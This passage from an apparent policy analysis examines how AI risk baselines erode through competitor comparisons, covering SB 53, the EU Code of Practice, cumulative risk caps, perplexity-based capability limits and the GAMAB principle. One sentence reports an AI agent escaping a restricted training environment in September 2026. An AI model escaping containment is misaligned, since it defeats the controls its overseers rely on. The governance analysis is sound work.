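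| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Increase from one more developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer raises the chance of catastrophe by 2.88 percentage points, from 86.4% to 89.28%. The other two can truthfully say the same of themselves, because the chance would fall to 86.4% if any one of the three withdrew. Their three figures add up to 8.64 points, so more than 80 points of risk do not appear in any developer's assessment.

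The assumptions are simple. If the developers use similar technology, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the third will add even less risk. If the third makes the other two hurry, it will add more. But the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. When several developers could each cause the same catastrophe, each one's marginal risk can be small because the others are so dangerous.

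### Whether total risk is the right standard

Regulators in other dangerous industries do not usually let companies excuse a risk by pointing to their rivals. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting a company lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

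However, these limits cap the risk regulators will accept from each aircraft or plant, not from the whole industry. If airlines fly 100 million hours a year and every aircraft just meets the standard, we should expect one such failure every ten years. If they fly twice as much, we should expect one every five years, even though every aircraft still meets the standard.

A limit on the total risk from AI would be harder to define. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the possible harms include financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from biological weapons, discrimination and declining public trust, and there is no obvious way to add these together. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is safe in every other respect. Some traditional risk management methods let a company offset a new risk with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. By that reasoning,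 a model that helps hackers might be acceptable if it helps programmers repair more flaws than hackers can exploit.

Defenses also change in response to new models. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that anyone assessing marginal risk anticipate this, since open models may contribute to better defenses. But they warn that existing defenses may be overwhelmed, such as the police forces that investigate AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

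Suppose investigators can handle 1,000 cases a month, and each new image generator adds 200 cases a month. They can handle the cases from the first five generators, but the sixth leaves 200 a month uninvestigated, and each later one adds another 200. A regulator who had taken the first five results as evidence that new generators do little harm would be wrong about the sixth. In this example, the regulator can foresee the problem only by tracking the total number of cases.

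Total risk therefore matters even though nobody can express it as a single number. But a high total does not justify refusing every new item, because refusing a redundant item does not lower the total.

### The self-torturer

A sequence of reasonable decisions can lead to an unreasonable result even when one person makes all of them. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone who wears a device that sends an electric current through the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a version in which the device has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week, the person can try all the settings, but must then return to the current one and decide whether to move up by one. Each move up earns the person $10,000, and the person can never permanently go back to a lower setting.

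The person feels no difference between one setting and the next, so each move up seems to earn money without adding pain. But the highest settings cause excruciating pain. The person prefers each setting to the one before it, all the way up to 1,000, but also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Someone who acts on every preference between neighboring settings will end up in agony with $10 million.

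The self-torturer uses a moving baseline, because at each step they compare the next setting with the current one. If they compared it with setting 0 instead, they would at some point stop, because the pain would no longer be worth the money earned so far. Open-weight releases are similar because each brings an immediate benefit, may add only a little danger, and is permanent.

Many philosophers, including Quinn, think the mistake is to consider each turn of the dial on its own. In the University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson explains that the person should look at the whole sequence, choose a reasonable place to stop and keep to it. The stopping point is somewhat arbitrary. Elson would accept £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, but thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable. If he is right, arbitrariness is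 not a good reason to reject fixed limits on risk, though it is a common complaint about them.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to environmental damage in 2006. In Elson's summary, people accept tiny increases in greenhouse gases every day in return for food, flights and air conditioning. Each increase is negligible, but together they wreck the climate. Environmental damage is often blamed on conflicts of interest, in which some people benefit from pollution that harms others. The self-torturer has no such conflict, so even a country with a single set of goals could gradually ruin its own environment.

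Some philosophers deny that judging each step separately is the mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* discusses a reply by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who argue that each step does add some expected pain. Suppose the person tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. If they call one setting "moderately painful" on 3.7% of occasions and the next on 4%, that is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, so they should expect slightly more pain from moving up. Eventually, the extra pain will no longer be worth the extra money, and a person who weighs each step correctly will stop.

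If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, better measurement might solve part of the problem for AI too. An evaluator who detected every small increase in risk and weighed it against the benefits would refuse the first release that was not worth it. But this would not work with a fixed tolerance, which ignores the benefits and how high the total risk already is.

Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the example of smoking. Suppose each cigarette has the same very small chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer, and gives the same pleasure. The smoker faces an identical choice every time, so if the first cigarette is worth the risk, so is the ten-thousandth. But smoking all of them makes cancer very likely. On this view, the smoker has a goal, such as a long and healthy life, that unlimited smoking defeats, even though no single cigarette does.

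Some AI accidents could follow the same pattern. If each new model had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39% after 100 models. The hundredth model would be no more dangerous than the first, so a regulator could not use marginal risk alone to decide when to stop approving new models, even if it could measure that risk perfectly.

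A person who chooses a stopping point still has to decide what could justify moving it. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) discusses an approach based on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Companies face this question whenever they revise a safety framework. New evidence that a capability is less dangerous than they thought would be a good reason to move a limit, but a next model that exceeds the limit only slightly would not be, because the same will be true of each small step beyond it.

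### Developers and regulators face different choices

The self-torturer is the only person who can turn the dial. An AI developer is more like one of several people whose dials all control the same device. If it refuses to turn its own, a rival may turn another and take the money. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, this competitive disadvantage may leave companies unable to keep to a fixed standard without industry-wide or international standards.

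A careful developer could even increase total harm by holding back. In the earlier example, Company B's chatbot harms 1 in a million users and Company A's harms 1 in 100,000. If Company B delays an upgrade and 10 million of its users move to Company A, the number of them harmed rises from 10 to 100. This is a serious argument for comparing a release with what would happen without it.

The handicap may be smaller than companies fear. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff, and that strong safeguards can prepare a company for future regulation. But these advantages may not outweigh the cost of the safeguards.

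A developer that compares its release only with existing models can still underestimate its effect, because other companies will include the release in their baselines. Suppose a company weakens its safeguards and calculates that this adds 1 point of risk. Four competitors then cite that decision as a reason to weaken their own safeguards, and each adds another point. If they would otherwise have kept their safeguards, the company's decision has added 5 points, not 1. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor it is responding to. This limits how far it will follow, but the competitor's safeguards determine the limit.

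The usual calculation is therefore incomplete even as a counterfactual test. A full comparison of the world with and without a release would include the later releases it makes possible. Companies rarely have the information to predict those, but leaving them out amounts to assuming there are none.

A regulator with authority over every developer has more options than any one developer, so it should make a different comparison. In the example of the three developers, each one can only choose between an 86.4% and an 89.28% chance of catastrophe, while a regulator that could stop all three would be choosing between 89.28% and zero. Both use a counterfactual test and agree on every number. If the regulator assessed the developers one at a time, assuming that the other two would continue, it would overlook the option of stopping all three.

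Some courts already refuse to let companies excuse themselves individually for a harm they cause together. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have become ill anyway from exposure at the other four mines. Even protection at three mines would have made no difference, since the worker would still have been exposed at two. Some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold each company liable for failing to protect the worker.

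The analogy is closest when several models contribute to the same injury, for example when someone uses more than one to make sexual images of a person without consent. It shows that a legal system can decide many cases by marginal effects and abandon that test where every defendant has the same excuse. Courts may not treat AI companies the same way, and Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis.

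The erosion is therefore a good reason for regulators to do more than judge each release separately, but a weak reason to stop measuring marginal risk. Regulators need that measurement to avoid refusing harmless products, and developers need it to understand what they can change by acting alone. Ziosi and colleagues seem to take a similar view, since they classify the failure to account for accumulating risk as a shortcoming in how companies apply risk management, not as a conflict with its established principles.

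Most real regulators have less power than the one in the example. Elson points out that a medium-sized country that reduces its flights can lose some jobs while making a negligible difference to the climate. A government that controls only its own AI developers is in a similar position when a foreign company can publish an equally capable open model. It can judge domestic releases as a group by asking what would happen if it refused them all, but it has to treat foreign models as part of the baseline unless it reaches an agreement with the governments that control them.

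## Safeguards against baseline erosion in AI release policy

A government that cannot stop foreign developers can still decide what its own developers may count in the baseline. California did this in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and leaves other AI models out of one important comparison.

### Fixed baselines

*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data).

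Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent. The developer can leave this risk out if a chemistry textbook gives much the same explanation, but not if the only other source is a rival's open-weight model. Other companies' models therefore stay out of the baseline, just as American sales did not count toward foreign availability. A new journal article does enter the baseline, so the law does not count dangers from other sources as AI risks.

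The exclusion has a gap. If someone posts a model's explanation on an ordinary website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the next developer could cite it. But the exclusion covers only information, so a developer cannot use it to excuse a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself.

The law also does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. A large developer must follow its own framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments, but the framework could allow a release because rivals' models are equally dangerous.

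Legislators added the exemption for public information as a concession, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). To satisfy opponents, they also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 also defines the models it covers by a fixed threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, including any later fine-tuning. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build dangerous models without crossing that threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

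Anthropic used a fixed baseline in 2025, before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes how the company compared a model without safeguards with the world of 2023. The policy's competitor clause applied only later, when Anthropic chose the safeguards. A rival's release therefore could not make Anthropic's model look less dangerous, but it could lead to weaker safeguards.

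A fixed baseline date becomes more inconvenient every year, which creates pressure to move it. For example, under a 2009 American law, a company can avoid a full review of a new tobacco product by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. The comparison has to lead back to a product that was on the market on February 15, 2007.

In 2016 the FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes. Hardly any had been on sale in February 2007, the baseline date, so nearly every manufacturer faced a full review. Representatives Tom Cole and Sanford Bishop proposed a later date for such products, and a House committee approved the change, but Congress left it out of the final law. Even so, the FDA let most e-cigarettes already on sale stay on the market for about four years before their makers had to apply. The market can therefore keep changing under a fixed baseline if the regulator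 delays enforcing it.

AI developers would have a similar complaint about a 2023 baseline in 2030, when almost any new model might exceed it by a wide margin. Moving the date would sometimes be justified, for example if a scientific discovery made an attack easier without AI. A developer could distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones by reporting its results against both the old and new dates for a few years.

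**Control groups without AI.** Researchers often measure a model's "uplift", the help it gives, by comparing people who use it with a control group who do not. A pre-AI baseline requires a control group of people whom AI has not influenced, and they are becoming hard to find. Researchers can block chatbots during a test, but participants may have learned from them for years. Search engines also show AI-written answers, and websites contain AI-written text.

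Suppose a control group labelled "no AI" scored 20 points on a laboratory planning test in 2023, and a new control group with the same label scores 30 in 2027. If people using the latest model score 50, the model's uplift is 30 points over the old group but 20 over the new one, because the baseline has risen by 10 points.

Using the old score also has problems. The new participants may be better educated, the test questions may have leaked, and some of the 10 points may come from new textbooks rather than AI. Researchers could reduce these problems by running large control groups now, on tests they keep secret, and by recording how much each participant has used AI.

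Even a perfect fixed baseline only stops capability from rising in small steps. It does not limit harms that add together, such as accidents.

### References that have passed a full assessment

The European Union has tried to prevent chains of comparison like those among medical devices. Its rules against them are in a code of practice that AI developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and lists xAI as signing only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must find other ways to show they comply.

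The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For any given risk, the reference must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, which oversees these rules.
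2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the reference model, including its capabilities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from measurement error and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It also must not introduce a materially different way of causing harm. If it passes, the developer does not have to get an independent outside evaluation or publish a summary of its report on the model.

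Suppose model A scores 50 and has had a full assessment. Model B scores 51, which counts as a minor increase, so its developer skips the outside evaluation. Model C scores 52. If C's developer could use B as the reference, each small increase would allow another, as in the 510(k) procedure. But the Code requires the reference model to have had a full assessment, and it describes the outside evaluation as a part of that assessment from which B was exempt. C's developer would therefore have to compare C with A, and an increase of 2 points might be too large to count as minor.

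The Code does not state this ban outright, so B's developer could argue that it completed every part of the assessment that applied to B. The AI Office could rule out this argument by stating that a model excused from any part of the full assessment cannot serve as a reference.

Models that predate the Code can serve as references without a full assessment, which resembles the treatment of medical devices sold before 1976. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of advanced models already on the European market. This weakness should matter less over time, because a new model much more capable than o3 cannot use o3 as its reference.

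The second condition makes it hard to cite a rival's closed model. Under the Code, a company counts as knowing enough about its own models and about models for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. For other models, the company must allow a wide enough safety margin for what it does not know.

A developer that learns a reference model no longer qualifies has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped on the models that relied on the old one. American medical device law has no comparable deadline for devices descended from a recalled predicate.

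Six months is a long time if the models are dangerous. The Code's other provisions can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model sooner, but the developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A stricter rule could require a full assessment before any open-weight release, because correcting a mistaken comparison afterward would achieve little.

The rule also does not limit how many models developers can justify by citing the same reference. Fifty developers could each show that their model is no more dangerous than the reference, even if fifty such models cause far more accidents than one.

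Commitment 6 of the Code requires developers to protect models from theft, but exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one openly downloadable model. The exemption applies even if the open model is unsafe or has never been assessed. A single open release can therefore end the security duties for many weaker models, as it could have ended export controls under the AI Diffusion Rule.

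The exemption makes sense if the open model is better at everything a thief might want, but "inferior" can be hard to apply. Suppose an open model scores 80 on general ability and 40 on biology, while a closed model scores 75 and 60. The closed model is weaker overall but would be more useful to someone making a biological weapon. Security should depend on dangerous capabilities as well as the general score.

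The exemption does not affect the Code's other commitments. Developers must still define levels of dangerous capability, decide whether the model's risks are acceptable and allow a safety margin. Under these rules, a risk does not become acceptable just because a rival's model is worse, although each company chooses its own criteria.

However, the set of models the Code covers may change. The drafters expected its safety duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to keep the focus on the most advanced ones. If the Commission does this by repeatedly raising the threshold, a model as capable as the leading models of 2025 could be exempt from the duties in 2028 despite being no safer.

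### Conditions on following a competitor

OpenAI's competitor clause relies on conditions instead of a fixed reference. The Frontier Model Forum lists three: OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Suppose we rate safeguards in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Companies A and B are at level 10 when Company C releases an equally capable model with safeguards at level 4. If A and B follow OpenAI's third condition, each can drop to 5.

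| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C releases its model | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| A responds to C | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| B responds to C | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C weakens its safeguards | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| A and B respond again | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The condition prevents a race in which A and C keep undercutting each other. A and B never go below C. But they have lost 7 of their 10 levels of protection, and C, the least protective developer, has set the floor both times. With finer steps, A and B could stay just 0.1 above C's level.

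The first condition could stop A and B from following C if they apply it strictly. If many of A's users would never switch to C's model, A cannot honestly say that weakening its own safeguards adds little risk. But OpenAI assesses its own added risk, and there is no numerical threshold for a "meaningful" increase. Several companies could each conclude that their own change adds too little risk to matter.

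Public notice helps regulators and researchers detect such a series but does not oblige anyone to stop it. None of the three conditions requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor later improves its own. An expiry date would address this. For example, the policy could require OpenAI to return to the original level of safeguards unless it confirms every six months that the reason for the weaker ones still exists.

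Anthropic's clause, as the Forum described it in 2025, also committed the company to keep its safeguards more conservative than the competitor's. Anthropic promised to advocate for regulation as well, which might raise the minimum standard for every company. The other conditions only determine how close to that minimum a company may go.

### Cumulative caps and risk budgets

A cumulative cap can stop both kinds of accumulation, as the air quality increments do for pollution. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code has one. SB 53 concerns the harm from a single incident, and the Code's test is whether the risks from a particular model are acceptable. To apply a cap to AI, someone would have to choose a unit of measurement and keep a running total.

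**The unit.** The most natural unit is expected harm, which counts each possible outcome in proportion to its probability. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define the risk from an AI system over a given period as:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, L is the harm it would cause, and p is its probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 20,000 people, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that kills 50. Its expected harm is 2 deaths a year from attacks and 0.5 from accidents, or 2.5 in total. An annual cap of 10 expected deaths would allow four such models if their harms were additive.

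If all four models would help the same attackers with the same attack, adding their figures exaggerates the danger. The total might be only 4 expected deaths, with 2 from attacks and 2 from accidents across the four models. Whoever keeps the account would therefore have to re-estimate total harm after each release instead of adding up figures that developers calculated separately.

The larger problem is that nobody can observe these probabilities directly. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, a single model causes 20.5 expected deaths a year and exceeds the whole cap. A regulator might not discover the error until after an attack, and perhaps not even then, since one attack is weak evidence of whether its probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

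*CENTRY* tries to reduce this uncertainty by updating its risk estimates as a system operates. It divides a system's risk among its data, hardware and models, and changes how the system uses them when the estimates become too high. This risk budget covers only one system, so twenty systems that each stay within a budget of 1 expected death can still cause a total of 20 expected deaths.

A simpler unit would be a score on a dangerous-capability test. A regulator could, for example, set a maximum score for all open-weight models and check each new one against it. This would stop capability from rising in small steps, but it would not count how many people use the models or how many accidents they cause, so the regulator would need a second account for those.

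A company can keep an account for its own models but cannot see most of its rivals' data. An industry body can collect more information, but only from members who agree to share it. A national regulator can compel domestic companies to report but must still decide how to treat foreign open-weight models.

Suppose a country caps the total risk from AI releases at 10 units. Its own companies have used 7, and foreign releases have added 4. If the regulator counts the foreign releases, the total is 11, and the regulator must refuse every domestic model that adds any risk, which penalizes domestic companies for something they did not do. If the regulator leaves out the foreign releases, domestic companies can use 3 more units, and total risk can reach 14, which exceeds the cap. An international agreement could avoid this dilemma, but it would have to allocate shares among countries and companies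 that all want more.

Withdrawing a closed model could free part of the budget, much as closing a factory makes room for a new one. An open-weight model would use its share for as long as it remained useful to attackers. In fairness, it might therefore be assigned a larger share than a closed model with the same first-year risk.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on such thresholds too. Raman and colleagues recommend that many different groups help set the thresholds, and that the thresholds include a margin for uncertainty. But these thresholds apply to individual models or systems, so even a strict one would not cap the total risk.

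### Limits relative to human ability

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These limits would not depend on what rivals had already released. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

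They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him explaining that publishing OpenAI's scores would help competitors, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes how the measure works. After pretraining, the first stage of training, OpenAI tests a model on internal code kept out of the training data. The model's "loss" is the logarithm of its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations that would leave it as uncertain as it is. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models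 began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

A loss limit would set a fixed ceiling on one part of capability. If companies agreed not to go below a loss of 0.70, the limit would stay there even if a rival released a model at 0.65. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies could cross the first limit only after their ability to monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

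Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic does not mean the same as 0.80 at OpenAI. Pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on a general capability index.

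If a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned could be more dangerous. The risk that the limit was meant to control would then keep growing even if companies complied.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this leak. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held under a cap, companies would need a little under two years to make the progress they now make in one. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap forced companies to concentrate on other methods.

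The cap would therefore slow progress but not stop it. Pachocki suggested combining loss with other measurements, and a limit on both loss and tested capabilities would be harder to evade. A common test set could solve the problem of different scales, but it would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it. An outside organization would probably have to run the test.

It is unclear who would enforce any of this. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

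The word "evolving" also worries critics. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism goes too far if companies have to pass a demanding safety test before each increase, because failing the test would stop them. It has more force if they write and grade the test themselves.

A limit on AI capability relative to human abilities could also produce a baseline ratchet if those abilities include what people can do with AI. Suppose the limit is twice human ability, which starts at 100. Companies build a model at 200, people working with it improve to 150, and the limit rises to 300. A model at 300 then helps people reach 225, which raises the limit to 450. Each model complies with the limit but also raises it for the next one. Measuring what people can do without AI would prevent this, but researchers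 would again need a control group that AI had not influenced.

### Disclosure, delay and review

Some safeguards change the procedure around the test rather than the test itself. The simplest is to disclose the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI. Reporting results against both would be better.

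SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. The EU Code requires a version number and a list of changes whenever a signatory updates its framework. These rules make it harder to change a baseline unnoticed. But SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to name the baseline used for each result. Under the EU Code, a developer that relies on a reference model must give the AI Office a justification for the comparison, but the public may never see it.

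A waiting period could keep one company's bad decision from spreading immediately. American export officials could negotiate with foreign suppliers before giving up a control. Similarly, an AI company could announce that it was considering weaker safeguards and wait 90 days while governments, customers and other developers pressed the competitor to improve. In the earlier example, if Company C raised its safeguards from 4 to 8 during that time, A and B could not drop below 9.

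Delay is most useful when the competitor's model is closed, because its developer can still add safeguards. With an open-weight model, delay mainly gives defenders time to prepare. Delay also puts the company that waits at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. A waiting period that applied to every company would reduce this disadvantage.

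Regular reviews could reveal increases in risk that go unnoticed in individual release decisions. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, and the EU Code requires a similar assessment at least every 12 months. Signatories to the Code must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. But each company reviews its own models and policies, so every review can be satisfactory while risk across the industry rises.

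Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines data from different companies on the serious AI safety incidents it has reviewed. These reports could reveal a rise in accidents across companies. They would be less useful for tracking the risk of rare catastrophes, because a year without one does not show that the risk has stayed the same.

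A review also needs to lead to action early enough. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Suppose total risk rises by 2 points a year and new defenses take two years to build. If the limit is 20 points, work on the defenses has to start when risk reaches 16. If a government waits until risk reaches 20, risk will be 4 points over the limit by the time the defenses are ready.

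### Comparison with the safest existing system

The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system. This requirement does not loosen when other systems get worse. Because it applies to overall safety, a new train may have slightly more dangerous doors if better brakes make up for the added risk.

A principle of this kind, applied to AI, would compare each model's protection with the best in use. Suppose three chatbots with similar capabilities block 90%, 97% and 99% of attempts at serious misuse. Under a competitor clause like OpenAI's, the company whose chatbot blocks 99% might be able to drop to just above 90%. Under GAMAB, with the safest chatbot as the reference, a new chatbot would have to block at least 99%.

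A more dangerous model would need even better protection. If each successful misuse of the new chatbot caused twice as much harm, the chatbot would have to block 99.5% of attempts to keep expected harm the same. The comparison therefore has to cover the remaining harm as well as the quality of the safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a weaker version, in which developers promise standards as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share information about their safeguards. If that baseline is an average, it can still erode. Suppose three companies have protection levels of 90%, 97% and 99%, which average about 95.3%. If the best company drops to that average, the new average is 94.1%. If the company at 97% then drops to 94.1%, the average falls to 93.1%. A baseline set at the best company's level avoids this, as long as regulators keep the standard when that company withdraws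 its product or lowers its own protection.

The hardest part is deciding which systems are equivalent. If a model has a dangerous capability that no earlier model had, there may be nothing suitable to compare it with. An open-weight model would usually fail a comparison with an equally capable closed one, because users can remove its safeguards. Comparing it only with other open models would again include the existing danger in the baseline. Regulators would have to decide openly whether the benefits of open models justify a lower standard of protection.

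GAMAB also does not limit growth in use. If a chatbot gains ten times as many users and stays as safe, it will harm ten times as many people. The table compares the safeguards on this kind of harm and on capability that rises in small steps.

| Safeguard | When only the most capable item matters | When harms add together | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Stops small steps from adding up | Does not limit the total | Pressure to move the date; no control groups untouched by AI |
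| Fully assessed reference model | Stops long chains if partly assessed models cannot be references | Does not limit the total | Unclear wording; older models qualify without full assessment |
| Conditions on competitor clauses | Limit how far safeguards can fall | Do not limit the total | The least protective developer sets the floor |
| Cumulative cap | Stops increases above the cap | Stops increases above the cap | No reliable unit, and no authority over every developer |
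| Shared limit on perplexity | Slows the rise in capability | Does not limit the total | Other training methods can still raise capability |
| Disclosure, delay and review | Can reveal or slow the rise | Can reveal or slow the rise | Someone else has to act on the findings |
| Comparison with the safest system | Prevents weaker protection if the comparison includes remaining harm | Limits harm per user, but not the total | Hard to find an equivalent system |
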